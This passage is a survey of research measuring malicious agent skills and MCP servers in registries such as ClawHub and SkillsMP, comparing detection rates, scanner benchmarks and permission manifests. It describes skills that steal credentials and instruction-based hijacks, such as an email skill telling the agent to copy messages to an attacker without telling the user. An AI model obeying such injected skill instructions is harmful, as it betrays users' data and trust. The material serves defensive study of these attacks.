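Estimates of the share of malicious listings range from 0.1% to almost half. Holzbauer and colleagues found in March 2026 that ClawHub's scanners had marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious. Etteib and colleagues searched three registries and confirmed 131 of 134,934 skills as malicious. Most of this gap comes from differences in what researchers counted and whether a person checked it.

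Some counts include every listing a scanner flags. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 SKILL.md files with static rules and counted those above a threshold. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) counted the servers that a language model classified as deliberately built to do harm. In other studies, people reviewed at least some of the flagged listings. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) gives both kinds of count for ClawHub.

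| Source | Corpus and date | What they counted | Who confirmed it | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub, March 2026 | Skills marked suspicious by the registry's scanners | Nobody | 46.8% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | At least one vulnerability pattern | A language model | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 ClawHub skills, February 2026 | At least one critical finding | Nobody | 13.4% |
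| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills, February 2026 | Malicious skills | Koi, with an agent's help | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | 17,845 MCP projects, June 2025 | Servers "likely" malicious by design | A language model | 7.9% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | The same 31,132 skills | At least one high-severity pattern | A language model | 5.2% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | The same 3,984 skills | Malicious skills | Researchers, for some of the flagged skills | 1.9% |
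| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 skills, published August 2026 | Risk score above a threshold | Nobody | 1.75% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged pairs of skill and repository | Suspicious repositories | A language model | 0.52% of flagged pairs |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 ClawHub skills, May 2026 | "Malicious" verdicts | A language model | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 skills, published 2026 | Malicious skills | Two or three reviewers | 0.27% |
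| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Malicious behaviour in a sandbox run | Two reviewers | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills, published June 2026 | Malicious skills | Two reviewers | 0.10% |

In the three large crawls where people reviewed the flagged skills, they confirmed between 0.1% and 0.3% of all skills as malicious. These figures are probably too low, because nobody reviewed the skills that the scanners passed. Koi and Beurer-Kellner et al. reported much higher rates, but for a single registry in the week when the ClawHavoc campaign became known.

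*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis. The count has no denominator, so it can't be compared with any of these figures. Those 575 skills would be 20% of the skills Koi found on ClawHub in February, but only 0.7% of the 85,130 that Yang and colleagues later crawled.

### A quarter of skills with a vulnerability pattern

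*Agent Skills in the Wild* began with 42,447 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP. The researchers removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132.

Their scanner, SkillScan, first used static rules and a set of text classifiers to pick out candidates. A hit from either made a skill a candidate, and 12,847 skills had one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each candidate in full and gave a verdict with a confidence score. It needed a confidence of 0.6 to confirm a finding but 0.8 to overturn a static rule, a deliberate bias towards flagging. SkillScan ultimately flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of all those scanned.

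The 14 patterns range from dependencies without a fixed version to hidden instructions. The researchers gave each pattern a severity in advance, and each skill took the severity of its worst pattern. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the corpus) had only low-severity patterns, which usually indicate carelessness. Another 8.1% of the corpus reached medium severity. The remaining 1,619 flagged skills (5.2% of the corpus) had a high-severity pattern, and the paper describes them as likely malicious.

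The description of these 1,619 skills comes from a fixed severity table, and nobody examined the intent behind all of them. One of the high-severity patterns is downloading and running an outside script, which legitimate installers also do. When the researchers reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, they found clear signs of malice in 23. If the same proportion held for all 1,619, about 430 skills would be malicious, or 1.4% of the corpus, but the true number is probably lower because the 87 were the riskiest. The 5.2% is therefore better understood as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

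Two researchers also labelled 200 skills without seeing SkillScan's results. Measured against their labels, SkillScan had a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 86.7%, and it wrongly flagged 8 of 137 clean skills, a false positive rate of 5.8%. If *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, a flagged share can be corrected for both kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*) = (0.261 − 0.058) / (0.825 − 0.058) ≈ 26.5%.

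The scanner's errors almost cancel because vulnerability patterns are common. Malicious skills are too rare for that to happen. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, the same scanner would raise about 44 false alarms for each malicious skill it caught.

Security tools account for many of the false alarms. SkillScan flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills in a smaller sample, and of 60 that the researchers reviewed, about two-thirds behaved like legitimate tools. Most of the highest-scoring skills in *SkillsMetric* were also legitimate security tools. *SkillsMetric* calls its 1.75% a lower bound on risky content because the scan left out scripts, but the share of skills that are malicious could be lower, since many of the flagged ones may be harmless.

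In a registry-wide analysis, Unit 42 also attributed most of the cases it classified to developer oversight (81.1%) rather than adversarial intent (18.9%). These percentages are shares of the classified cases, not of all skills in the registry. It found multi-stage attack chains in 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the registry.

Even a count limited to vulnerabilities depends heavily on how they are defined. Li and colleagues found that 49.6% of the ClawHub skills whose dependencies they could resolve relied on a package version with a known flaw. An agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of these skills. They also confirmed that 315 skills, or 0.65% of the registry, had an exploitable path in their own code from the agent's input to command or code execution.

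Li and colleagues manually reviewed all 3,428 cases from their four main detectors, so they could also measure how often each detector was right. Precision was 95.0% for one type of risky installation command and 5.1% for credentials printed in a skill's output. Without the review, readers could not have known which raw totals to trust.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu and colleagues wanted to count only skills that behaved maliciously when run. In January 2026 they collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP. They searched the scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns and used GPT-5.2 to check each SKILL.md for attempts to manipulate the agent. This first filter selected 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the skills.

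The researchers ran every candidate skill in an isolated container that held decoy API and SSH keys and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. They invoked each skill through its documented entry points and with requests that a language model wrote to suit its description. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs and a 60-second limit.

The container recorded a warning sign in 762 cases, such as a decoy key leaving the machine or a connection to an undocumented address. Two researchers separately read each case's logs and code and compared what the skill did with what it claimed to do. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. This left 157 skills, or 3.7% of the candidates and 0.16% of the corpus.

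Most of the 605 skills the reviewers rejected were benign tools with security-related functions. Even a warning from a sandbox run was usually a false alarm, which supports the decision to review behaviour by hand.

The total leaves out any malicious skills that the first filter missed. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. If one in a thousand of those were malicious, the count would rise by 94, an increase of more than half.

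Liu and colleagues checked a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% of the sample to be attacks that needed several sessions to unfold and 4.9% to be legitimate security tools. The other 93.2% contained dormant triggers, meaning code or instructions that the 60-second run had not activated. It is unclear how many of these triggers were malicious. If none were, the sample implies about 78 missed attacks and an overall rate of 0.24%, but the rate would be about 4% if all of them were.

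There is also a case for a lower rate of 0.10%, which counts only the 95 skills that Yang and colleagues also judged malicious. Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed or delisted all 157 skills after receiving their report. The removals are weak evidence that the disputed skills are malicious, because an operator loses little by removing a listing that security researchers have called malicious.

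### Two attacker types and one large publisher

Liu and colleagues divide most of the 157 skills into two types. The 110 "Data Thieves" download and run outside code, usually to steal credentials. The 16 "Agent Hijackers" use written instructions to override the agent's limits. One email skill included instructions to copy messages to the attacker without mentioning it to the user. Another included an instruction not to ask the user questions. Another eight skills combined both techniques, and 23 used neither.

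The researchers measured the separation with an odds ratio, which is 1 when two techniques are unrelated and below 1 when they tend not to occur together. From these counts it is

(8 × 23) / (110 × 16) ≈ 0.1.

A registry would therefore miss most hijackers if it monitored only what code does, and most thieves if it looked only for manipulative instructions.

However, one publisher made 85 of the 157 skills. Each impersonated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines, including assurances that the user's credentials were safe. At least 83 of the 85 both collected credentials and ran outside code. Since only eight skills in the whole set combined the two techniques, at least 75 of the 110 Data Thieves came from this publisher. The odds ratio may therefore reflect one template as much as attackers in general.

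The same publisher also explains why the confirmed malicious rate was higher on SkillsMP (0.19%) than on skills.rest (0.08%). Its anonymised label indicates that it was on SkillsMP, where the rate would be 0.07% without its 85 skills. Guo and colleagues say that a few large campaigns dominate their ClawHub collection too.

### Snyk's 76 confirmed cases

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells security scanners. They scanned a historical copy of ClawHub in early February 2026, using rules and several language-model judges. They flagged 534 of 3,984 skills for at least one critical finding, which could be malicious code, prompt injection or a suspicious download. The team reviewed some of these by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious.

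The 76 confirmed malicious skills are a minimum, because the researchers say they did not have time to review every flagged skill. This may be the main reason Koi's total from the same week was over four times as large.

The count also depends on how republished skills are treated. The researchers counted multiple versions of a skill as one, but counted a copy published under a new name or account as a separate skill. They traced more than 40 skills with the same pattern to one party.

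Snyk reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and flagged none of the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The detection rate is partly circular, because the confirmed skills came from those the detectors had flagged. The false positive result comes from a small and unusually reputable group. Even with no false alarms in 100 skills, the true false positive rate could be around 3%, and at that rate the scan would have raised about 120 false alarms on ClawHub. The rate could well be higher for obscure skills than for popular ones.

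### What the 0.52% measures

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They doubted that the marketplaces' warning rates, 46.8% on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory, reflected real malice. On ClawHub, VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of the skills it had scanned and Cisco's scanner flagged 16.7%. On skills.sh, the rates ranged from 3.8% for Socket to 27.3% for the researchers' own GPT-5.3 reader. Five scanners had all examined the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh, but only 33 of those skills were flagged by all five.

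The share of skills a scanner flags can also change quickly. Less than three months later, at the end of May, Koc and colleagues found that VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of ClawHub's skills. The rate also depends heavily on the unit counted. On skills.sh, 19.3% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill, because many repositories contain several skills.

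Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that scanners misjudge skills by reading them without the project they belong to. To test this, they selected skills that both Cisco's scanner and their GPT-5.3 reader considered high-risk. This gave 8,153 pairs of a flagged skill and a repository containing it. They excluded ClawHub skills, which have no linked repository, and skills at the top level of a repository, which have no surrounding project to compare. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887.

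A language model then compared each skill with its repository's documentation and code. The researchers combined this assessment, weighted at 70%, with facts such as the project's age and popularity, weighted at 30%. Only 15 of the 2,887 pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is therefore a share of pairs that two scanners had already flagged, not of the 238,180 skills. Applied to all 8,153 pairs, it would give about 42 suspicious ones, but that estimate doesn't cover skills that only one scanner flagged or ClawHub as a whole.

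The 15 suspicious pairs include only those where the skill fits the repository's code but the repository itself looks suspicious and is not a security tool. A malicious skill in an otherwise respectable repository would not be counted. Another 121 pairs had a low overall score because the repository gave the skill little support or was immature, but that alone did not classify them as suspicious.

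Two researchers manually checked only 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. With so small a sample, that result is compatible with as many as 15% of the flagged repositories being harmful. The study makes a good case that most alerts on skills in ordinary repositories are false, but it doesn't provide a rate of malicious skills.

### Whether an attacker could build a convincing repository

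Repository context is useful only if attackers find it hard to imitate, and much of it is easy to imitate. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could write harmless-looking documentation and code and hide malicious behaviour elsewhere. To save money, they gave their model only short extracts from the instructions and documentation and from at most three other files in each repository, so it could easily have missed such behaviour.

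A repository's popularity and age would not have helped much in identifying flagged skills. Of the repositories with flagged skills, 43.4% had no stars and 66.5% had never been forked on GitHub, but a random comparison group looked much the same. A rule against new and unpopular projects would mostly penalise honest beginners.

Attackers can also use a real project's context to make malicious content look legitimate. One malicious skill in the collection of Liu and colleagues was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that led the agent to upload the user's files. ThreatRoundup describes a larger case from November 2026, in which AIR Security found 487 public repositories carrying the same trojan. Twenty of them belonged to real developers, and the attacker had altered them using a stolen GitHub token. Those projects had genuine histories and code, so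 checking the project around the trojan would have made it look more legitimate.

Context can still help an operator decide which alerts to review first. Holzbauer and colleagues put the cost of checking it at about one cent per pair, or a fifth of that when the model provider reuses text it has already processed. But an operator should not dismiss an alert about something specific, such as a new upload step, because the repository is respectable. Comparing a skill with the original it was copied from would reveal such a step more reliably than checking whether the skill's topic fits the project.

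### MCP servers and submitted skills

Counts of malicious MCP servers are older and less thorough. For its June 2025 scan, VirusTotal searched GitHub for terms related to the protocol, then used dependency files, import statements and other clues to identify 17,845 likely servers. It analyzed each project with a Gemini model, which flagged so many vulnerabilities in the first few hundred that VirusTotal changed the prompt to focus on signs of deliberate malice.

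The model marked 1,408 projects, or 7.9%, as likely malicious by design. A VirusTotal researcher checked some of them and found demonstrations by security researchers and small beginners' examples without basic protections. The model had flagged these examples on the assumption that nobody would make such mistakes by accident. VirusTotal did not give the number of confirmed malicious servers, so the 7.9% is only the share of projects that the model flagged. The projects came from a GitHub search, and many may never have appeared in a registry or had any users.

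*Agent Skills in the Wild* cites another early study, which found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Neither figure can be used to estimate how many servers in today's registries are malicious.

More recently, VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills for a series that includes *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Submissions are a poor basis for a registry-wide rate, even when the analysis is accurate. Some people submit a file because they already suspect it, which raises the malicious share. ClawHub has also submitted new uploads automatically, which probably lowers it.

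### Removed skills and copies

A crawl finds only what is available on the day. Of the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed in ClawHub's history, eight were still available when they published. The historical rate of 1.9% describes what attackers uploaded. Counting only those eight would give about 0.2%, which is closer to what a user could still install.

Most of the large studies used crawls, so they missed listings that moderators or attackers had already deleted. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of the original collection, had missing repositories. The researchers warn that malicious skills were probably overrepresented among them. Developers also delete or rename repositories for ordinary reasons, so the size of the error is unknown.

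Removing duplicates can raise or lower the measured rate of malicious listings, because both honest developers and attackers copy skills. Comparing hashes also removes only exact copies. Of the 487 repositories in the AIR case, 413 were forks, and any identical skills in them would be counted once, but the 85 brand impersonations would all be counted because each differed slightly from the others. Researchers could avoid this problem by also reporting the number of publishers or campaigns, which would distinguish one busy attacker from many independent ones.

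Rates also become outdated as the pools grow. When Liu and colleagues repeated their crawl later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. If the number of malicious skills had stayed the same, their share would have fallen by more than 90%.

These rates don't measure the chance that a particular user will install something malicious, because they count every listing equally, no matter how many people install it. Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh in February, which suggests that ordinary users then faced a lower risk than the registry-wide figures imply. But by August, the malicious family that Zenity found there had over 1.7 million recorded installs.

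## What listings can do, and what they declare

Every count of malicious listings depends on a judgement about intent. A registry can measure what a listing could reach once installed without judging intent. A backup skill that reads private files and sends them over the network has the same reach whether or not its author is honest. Even an honest author's skill can do damage if an attacker takes it over or an injected instruction misdirects the agent. In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues published a study that measured both reach and intent for 6,309 skills.

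### Three ratings for each skill

The sample contained 3,947 skills from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, scanned between 28 July and 25 August. The researchers sampled by popularity, using stars on SkillsMP and downloads on ClawHub, and left out the most popular skills and those nobody used. Their percentages therefore describe only the middle of each registry.

A Claude model read every file in each skill, while fixed rules checked for signs such as passwords left in the code and invisible characters. An agent then ran the skills in a sandbox that recorded programs, tool calls and network traffic, and a second model, usually Google's Gemini, assessed the recordings. Liu and colleagues had run only the 4.4% of their skills that an earlier filter had flagged as suspicious. Pandey and colleagues ran all but three of theirs, regardless of what the first reading had found, so the runs included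 skills with wide reach and no sign of malice.

The system rated three things separately:

- **Threat** is the evidence of malicious intent. A score of at least 0.5 makes a skill suspicious, and 0.7 makes it malicious.
- **Risk** is the severity of what could go wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10. It depends on how far the skill's capabilities reach and on factors that amplify them, such as acting autonomously or keeping a memory.
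- **Capability** is a list of what the skill appears able to do, with no judgement about severity or intent.

These ratings come from a scanner that Metano Labs builds and operates, and three of the five researchers work there. Nobody outside the company has evaluated it. When the team rescanned 89 skills, 84% received the same verdict as before.

### Wide reach is common and malice is rare

Half of the skills showed evidence that they could run shell commands, 35% that they could read files, 31% each that they could write files and use the network, and 13% that they could access credentials. Seven in ten had at least one elevated capability. The shell figure matters most because a skill that can run shell commands can usually use them to read files and access the network.

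Only 338 skills, or 5.4%, received a suspicious or malicious verdict. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were attack tools published as such, which may be intended for authorised testers. The verdicts and risk levels compare as follows:

| Risk level | Benign | Suspicious | Malicious | Share benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 98% |
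| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 85% |
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 75% |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 95% |

Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest risk levels, 1,306 had a benign verdict, so a registry that checks only for malice would pass them. No suspicious or malicious skill had a low risk rating, but that result is weaker than it looks because the same model's reading contributed to both scores. A model that flags a skill as suspicious or malicious may also rate its reach more severely.

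Flagging every skill with an elevated capability would be too broad, since at least 1,250 of them had a risk score of zero. Pandey and colleagues suggest reviewing particular combinations instead. They found 397 skills that could both access credentials and use the network, and 628 that combined private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The second combination is enough for an indirect prompt injection to steal data, although the count shows only that the path existed. The researchers consider these groups small enough for people to read, which is true of their sample. But if the same share held across the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues crawled on ClawHub, about 8,500 would have the second combination.

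Popular skills still need review. The share of skills with a notable risk rose from 35.5% in the least popular SkillsMP group to 42.6% in the most popular, and from 62.4% to 69.6% on ClawHub, probably because popular skills do more.

### Reading and running find different problems

The initial reading and the sandbox run often flagged different skills. The counts below use each method's own findings, so they differ slightly from the published verdicts:

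| Flagged by | Threat | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 11 | 978 |
| Reading only | 292 | 1,653 |
| Sandbox run only | 33 | 708 |

Part of the explanation is that some problems are visible only in the files. The reading flagged 703 skills for relying on unvetted outside components, while the sandbox run flagged one. A run reveals such a problem only if the agent happens to use the component. One family of skills included a setup script that permanently changes the agent's settings, but none of the skills' other files mentioned it, so the agent never ran it. The run flagged more skills than the reading did for effects that spread beyond the component where they started (730 against 526).

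The sandbox recorded shell use for only 518 skills, about one in twelve, although half appeared capable of it. In every control run the team made, the agent also used the shell and read environment variables, so a skill may not have caused either behavior. The sandbox recorded environment reads for exactly 518 skills too, and the team read a batch of the same size with a different Claude model, so the count may reflect how the system logged that batch. The static figures are a better guide to what a skill could do, and the sandbox figures are at most a partial record of what happened in one session.

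### The allowed-tools field

Users see little of this reach before they install a skill. The open skill format has one field that resembles a list of permissions, allowed-tools, which Agent Skills defines as an optional, experimental list of "pre-approved" tools. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that in Claude Code this field removes confirmation prompts but doesn't restrict which tools the agent can use. In its example, a skill that saves code changes lists three git commands. When the user invokes the skill, the agent can run those commands without asking for confirmation until the user sends another message. Every other tool remains available under the user's ordinary permission settings.

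A skill can therefore give itself broad access, and Anthropic advises users to check the field before running Claude Code in a repository that contains skills. A user's rules against a tool still override the field, and a company can make Claude Code ignore it in personal and project skills. Claude Code also has a disallowed-tools field that does remove tools while a skill is active, but the skill's author fills it in, and a malicious author has no reason to use it.

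Other agents vary in how they treat the field. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same kind of pre-approval in GitHub Copilot CLI, whereas in Docker the list can restrict the tools that some skills inherit from the main agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) notes that the format doesn't define how agents should enforce the field. Filling it in may therefore loosen controls in one agent and tighten them in another.

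The format also has no field for the files a skill reads, the addresses it contacts or the credentials it uses. Authors can mention these in a free-text compatibility field, but software cannot reliably check prose against what a skill does.

### Why skill authors understate and Android developers overstated

Few authors use allowed-tools. Of the 6,061 skills whose metadata Pandey and colleagues could parse, 770 (12.7%) listed any tools. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) reports similar shares among software-engineering skills, 15.0% of 13,206 on skills.sh and 12.5% of 16,244 in developers' own repositories.

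Pandey and colleagues compared the 770 lists with what each skill appeared able to do, using only the five types of capability that the field can express. Of these lists, 457 (59%) left something out, 304 (39%) included something the skill did not need, and 157 did both. The other 166 (22%) matched. Lists most often left out shell commands and network access. On ClawHub, 88% of lists left something out, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

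"Understated" is a harsh word for these lists. The field only removes prompts, so an author who leaves out the shell makes the agent more likely to ask the user first, which is the cautious choice. Listing an unnecessary tool does more harm because it removes a prompt needlessly. The 59% therefore shows that the field poorly describes what skills can do, but not that authors are hiding anything.

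Android has the opposite problem. The operating system blocks any access an app has not requested, and researchers found that developers tended to request more permissions than they needed. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app breaks if its developer forgets a permission, while requesting an unnecessary one does the developer little harm. A skill author who forgets to declare a tool causes at most an extra prompt. If agents start to enforce declarations, skill authors will probably start declaring more than they need too.

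### Manifests that the agent enforces

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Android approach to skills. Each skill has a manifest, a file that lists capabilities such as reading files or sending data to the web. Each entry allows the action, denies it or requires the user's confirmation, and can also limit it, for example to one folder. SkillGuard checks every tool call against the manifest before the agent runs it. Because one shell command can do many things, a small agent first reads the command and any script it runs to work out which capabilities they need.

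In one example, an attacker adds a "backup" step to a skill for editing Word documents. The step runs a script that sends the document to an outside server. The manifest allows the skill to read files but not to send data to the web, so SkillGuard blocks the script without having to determine whether the step is malicious.

In tests of SkillGuard with three coding agents and 50 skills containing injected attacks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.3% to 20.7% when the injected text blended into the skill, and from 36.7% to 18.0% when it was obvious. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, entirely because Codex CLI went from completing 40 of 41 tasks to 32. Token use rose by about a quarter.

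Many of the remaining attacks used permissions the skill already had. In one, an email skill forwarded the whole inbox to an outside address, which requires the same permissions as sending a normal email. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network access to named addresses. This would stop uploads to an unknown server, but probably not the forwarded emails, which, like the copies from postmark-mcp, leave through the service the skill is supposed to use.

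The test also relied on trustworthy manifests, which the researchers wrote from the harmless versions of the skills. This fits an attack in which someone alters a skill but cannot change its manifest. A malicious publisher who writes the manifest can request network access, and someone then has to decide whether the request is reasonable.

It is not obvious who should decide which permissions to grant. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) suggests that agents ask the user, but warns that people tire of approval prompts and tend to grant too much. Language models also make mistakes. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included others it didn't need.

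Pandey and colleagues propose that the registry or an independent assessor derive a profile from the skill's files. The profile would give the evidence and uncertainty for each capability, and the assessor would sign it for one exact version. They have not built such a system. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a related manifest for MCP servers. The publisher signs the manifest, and its permissions expire after a set time.

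### Skill cards

A skill card describes a skill for people, covering its owner, purpose, output, known risks and version. NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* defines a card as complete when a reviewer can understand these things before opening the source code. The card should describe risks precisely. "The skill uses APIs" is too vague, whereas a useful entry would state that the skill sends package names to OSV.dev and should not send source code or secrets. A reviewer can check that entry against the skill's network traffic.

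Software can fill in the required fields of NVIDIA's card template for a person to verify. But a card does not stop an agent from doing anything, and an inaccurate one may give users false confidence. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* therefore combines the card with a scan and a signature. It also asks reviewers to check that the skill's metadata declares its network, shell, file and environment access, and that the skill's purpose justifies that access. The open format has no standard fields for most of this information. Publishers can put it in a general-purpose metadata field, but Claude Code does not act on that field's contents.

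### When broad access is legitimate

Many useful skills need broad access. A skill that deploys a website has to run commands, use credentials and contact a server, so a high risk rating may reflect little more than the skill's purpose. Even without knowing the author's intentions, a reviewer can check whether the skill names the servers it contacts and the credentials it uses, and the agent can block access to any that aren't named.

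Access is harder to judge when the need for it changes between requests. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that analyses code repositories and can upload its report. The upload is appropriate if the user asks to share the report, but excessive if the user wants only a local summary. A fixed manifest that permits uploads would allow them in both cases.

SkillScope tests for such excesses by generating requests that a skill could plausibly receive and running them with and without a suspect action. An action is excessive if the request did not authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. When a user asked one skill for tracking work sessions to show a graph of the past week, it also collected the computer's command history and sent data to an outside Telegram account.

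Wu and colleagues found excessive actions in 6,590 (9.6%) of 68,312 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP. The other study found an elevated capability in seven in ten skills, a far larger share. The samples and methods differ, but the gap suggests that most broad access serves a skill's stated purpose.

SkillScope can also rewrite a skill so that an excessive action happens only when a request calls for it. In tests, this reduced excessive actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task. However, the new condition is often just another instruction in SKILL.md that the model has to interpret and follow, so it is a weaker limit than a permission check that runs outside the model.

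## Scanner tests on listings known to be malicious or benign

Researchers measure recall by running scanners on skills already known to be malicious or benign. In June 2026 Guo and colleagues ran ten scanners in twelve configurations on MalSkillBench, their collection of 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills.

### How the collection came together

Of the malicious skills, 703 (less than a fifth) came from real campaigns and another 27 from the test suites of existing scanners. Guo and colleagues generated the remaining 3,214. The skills from real campaigns were mostly variations on one attack, so a scanner could score well on them by recognising only that attack.

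The team began with three attack vectors. In a code attack, the harm is in a script or a block of code. In an instruction attack, it is in the written text and any scripts are harmless. A mixed attack divides the harm between the text and a script. Nine harmful behaviours, such as stealing credentials or installing malware, can use any of the three vectors. Six more, such as giving the agent a new goal, work only through instructions. With four ways of placing a code attack in a skill and three for each of the other vectors, this gives

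9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 combinations.

For each combination, a language model with its refusals removed wrote candidate skills. It drew on malicious PyPI packages and on published prompt injections, and disguised each attack as a legitimate skill from SkillsMP. The team loaded each candidate into a sandboxed coding agent, gave the agent an ordinary task matching the skill's description, and recorded its system calls and replies.

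A candidate passed if the recording contained a sign of the intended harm, such as a connection to a particular address, or if a second model judged, with a confidence of at least 0.7, that an intended behaviour had occurred. Rejected candidates went back to the first model with an explanation. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed. Two researchers checked 300 of them and agreed with every label.

This check is stronger for code than for instructions. A typical code attack left seven matching signs in the recording, and a typical mixed attack left six. Instruction attacks leave few such signs, so the second model usually had to judge the agent's reply. It accepted a skill if the agent either obeyed the injected text or recognised the injection and refused, so some of the 1,300 instruction-only skills may have done no harm in the sandbox. They are still attempted attacks, but the rule favours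 blatant ones because an agent is more likely to notice and refuse them.

The benign skills were the 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub. False alarms on these would affect the most users, but the skills had already passed ClawHub's own screening.

### Recall against false alarms

Scanners that caught most of the malicious skills also flagged many benign ones:

| Scanner | Method | Recall | Precision | False positives (of 4,000) |
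|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | Rules and model | 98.4% | 80.5% | 937 |
| Cisco with a model | Rules and model | 92.7% | 71.4% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Model | 86.6% | 84.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Rules | 84.0% | 56.6% | 2,542 |
| Cisco without a model | Rules | 35.6% | 78.5% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Rules | 28.7% | 93.2% | 82 |
| Sentry, static mode | Rules | 28.7% | 67.3% | 548 |
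| VirusTotal | Antivirus engines | 21.6% | 99.5% | 4 |
| Skill Security Scan | Rules | 8.7% | 28.5% | 858 |

The last scanner flagged a larger share of benign skills (21.5%) than of malicious ones, so it was worse than random guessing at telling them apart.

Guo and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how the scanners judge a skill. Model-based scanners read a skill's text and scripts together and try to infer intent, which helps them recognise unfamiliar attacks but also makes them flag benign skills that install helpers or ask for access tokens. Scanners that look for specific known signs avoid those false alarms, but they miss the many harmful steps that look like ordinary setup and contain no such sign.

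### Attacks written only in the instructions

Most tools did much worse when the harm was entirely in the text. These are the shares of generated skills that four configurations caught:

| Scanner | Code | Instructions | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Cisco with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
| Cisco without a model | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

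A code attack has to open a file, start a program or contact a server, and a scanner can look for that step. An instruction attack may only change what the agent tells its user. Honest skills also assign the agent a role, restrict its answers and set goals, so the scanner has to determine whether a skill's instructions serve its advertised task. The two middle scanners did worst on skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills and Cisco's scanner with a model caught 32.1%.

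Sentry, the best scanner, had 98.4% recall on the whole collection. It caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, and its recall exceeded 91% on each of the 15 behaviours. Its main weakness was its 937 false positives. The paper's abstract misleadingly gives 98.4% as Sentry's recall on code attacks. The abstract's claim that Sentry "collapses" on prompt injection applies to other tools.

### VirusTotal on real samples

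VirusTotal's recall rises from 21.6% overall to 87.9% on the 703 real skills alone. This is higher than AI-Infra-Guard's recall but lower than that of Sentry's full mode and Cisco's scanner with a model (98.2%). Most of the real skills deliver malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only three of the 33 that steal credentials and three of the 18 that send out other data. It caught about 7% of the generated skills and test-suite samples.

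Timing probably also raised VirusTotal's recall. The real collection began with public disclosures, so antivirus companies had been able to study many of these attacks before the test. A registry needs to know how VirusTotal performs on the day of an upload, when recall may be lower. Two months after JFrog disclosed one of the skills that Unit 42 found, VirusTotal still rated it clean.

The benign skills also favoured VirusTotal. ClawHub had blocked uploads based on VirusTotal's verdicts, so skills that the scanner flagged as malicious were unlikely to reach the list of most downloaded skills. VirusTotal's four false positives are therefore a poor indication of how it would perform on unscreened uploads.

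### Combining tools

Guo and colleagues also tested five malicious-package scanners and six prompt-injection detectors. Using one of each would seem to cover both a skill's code and its written instructions.

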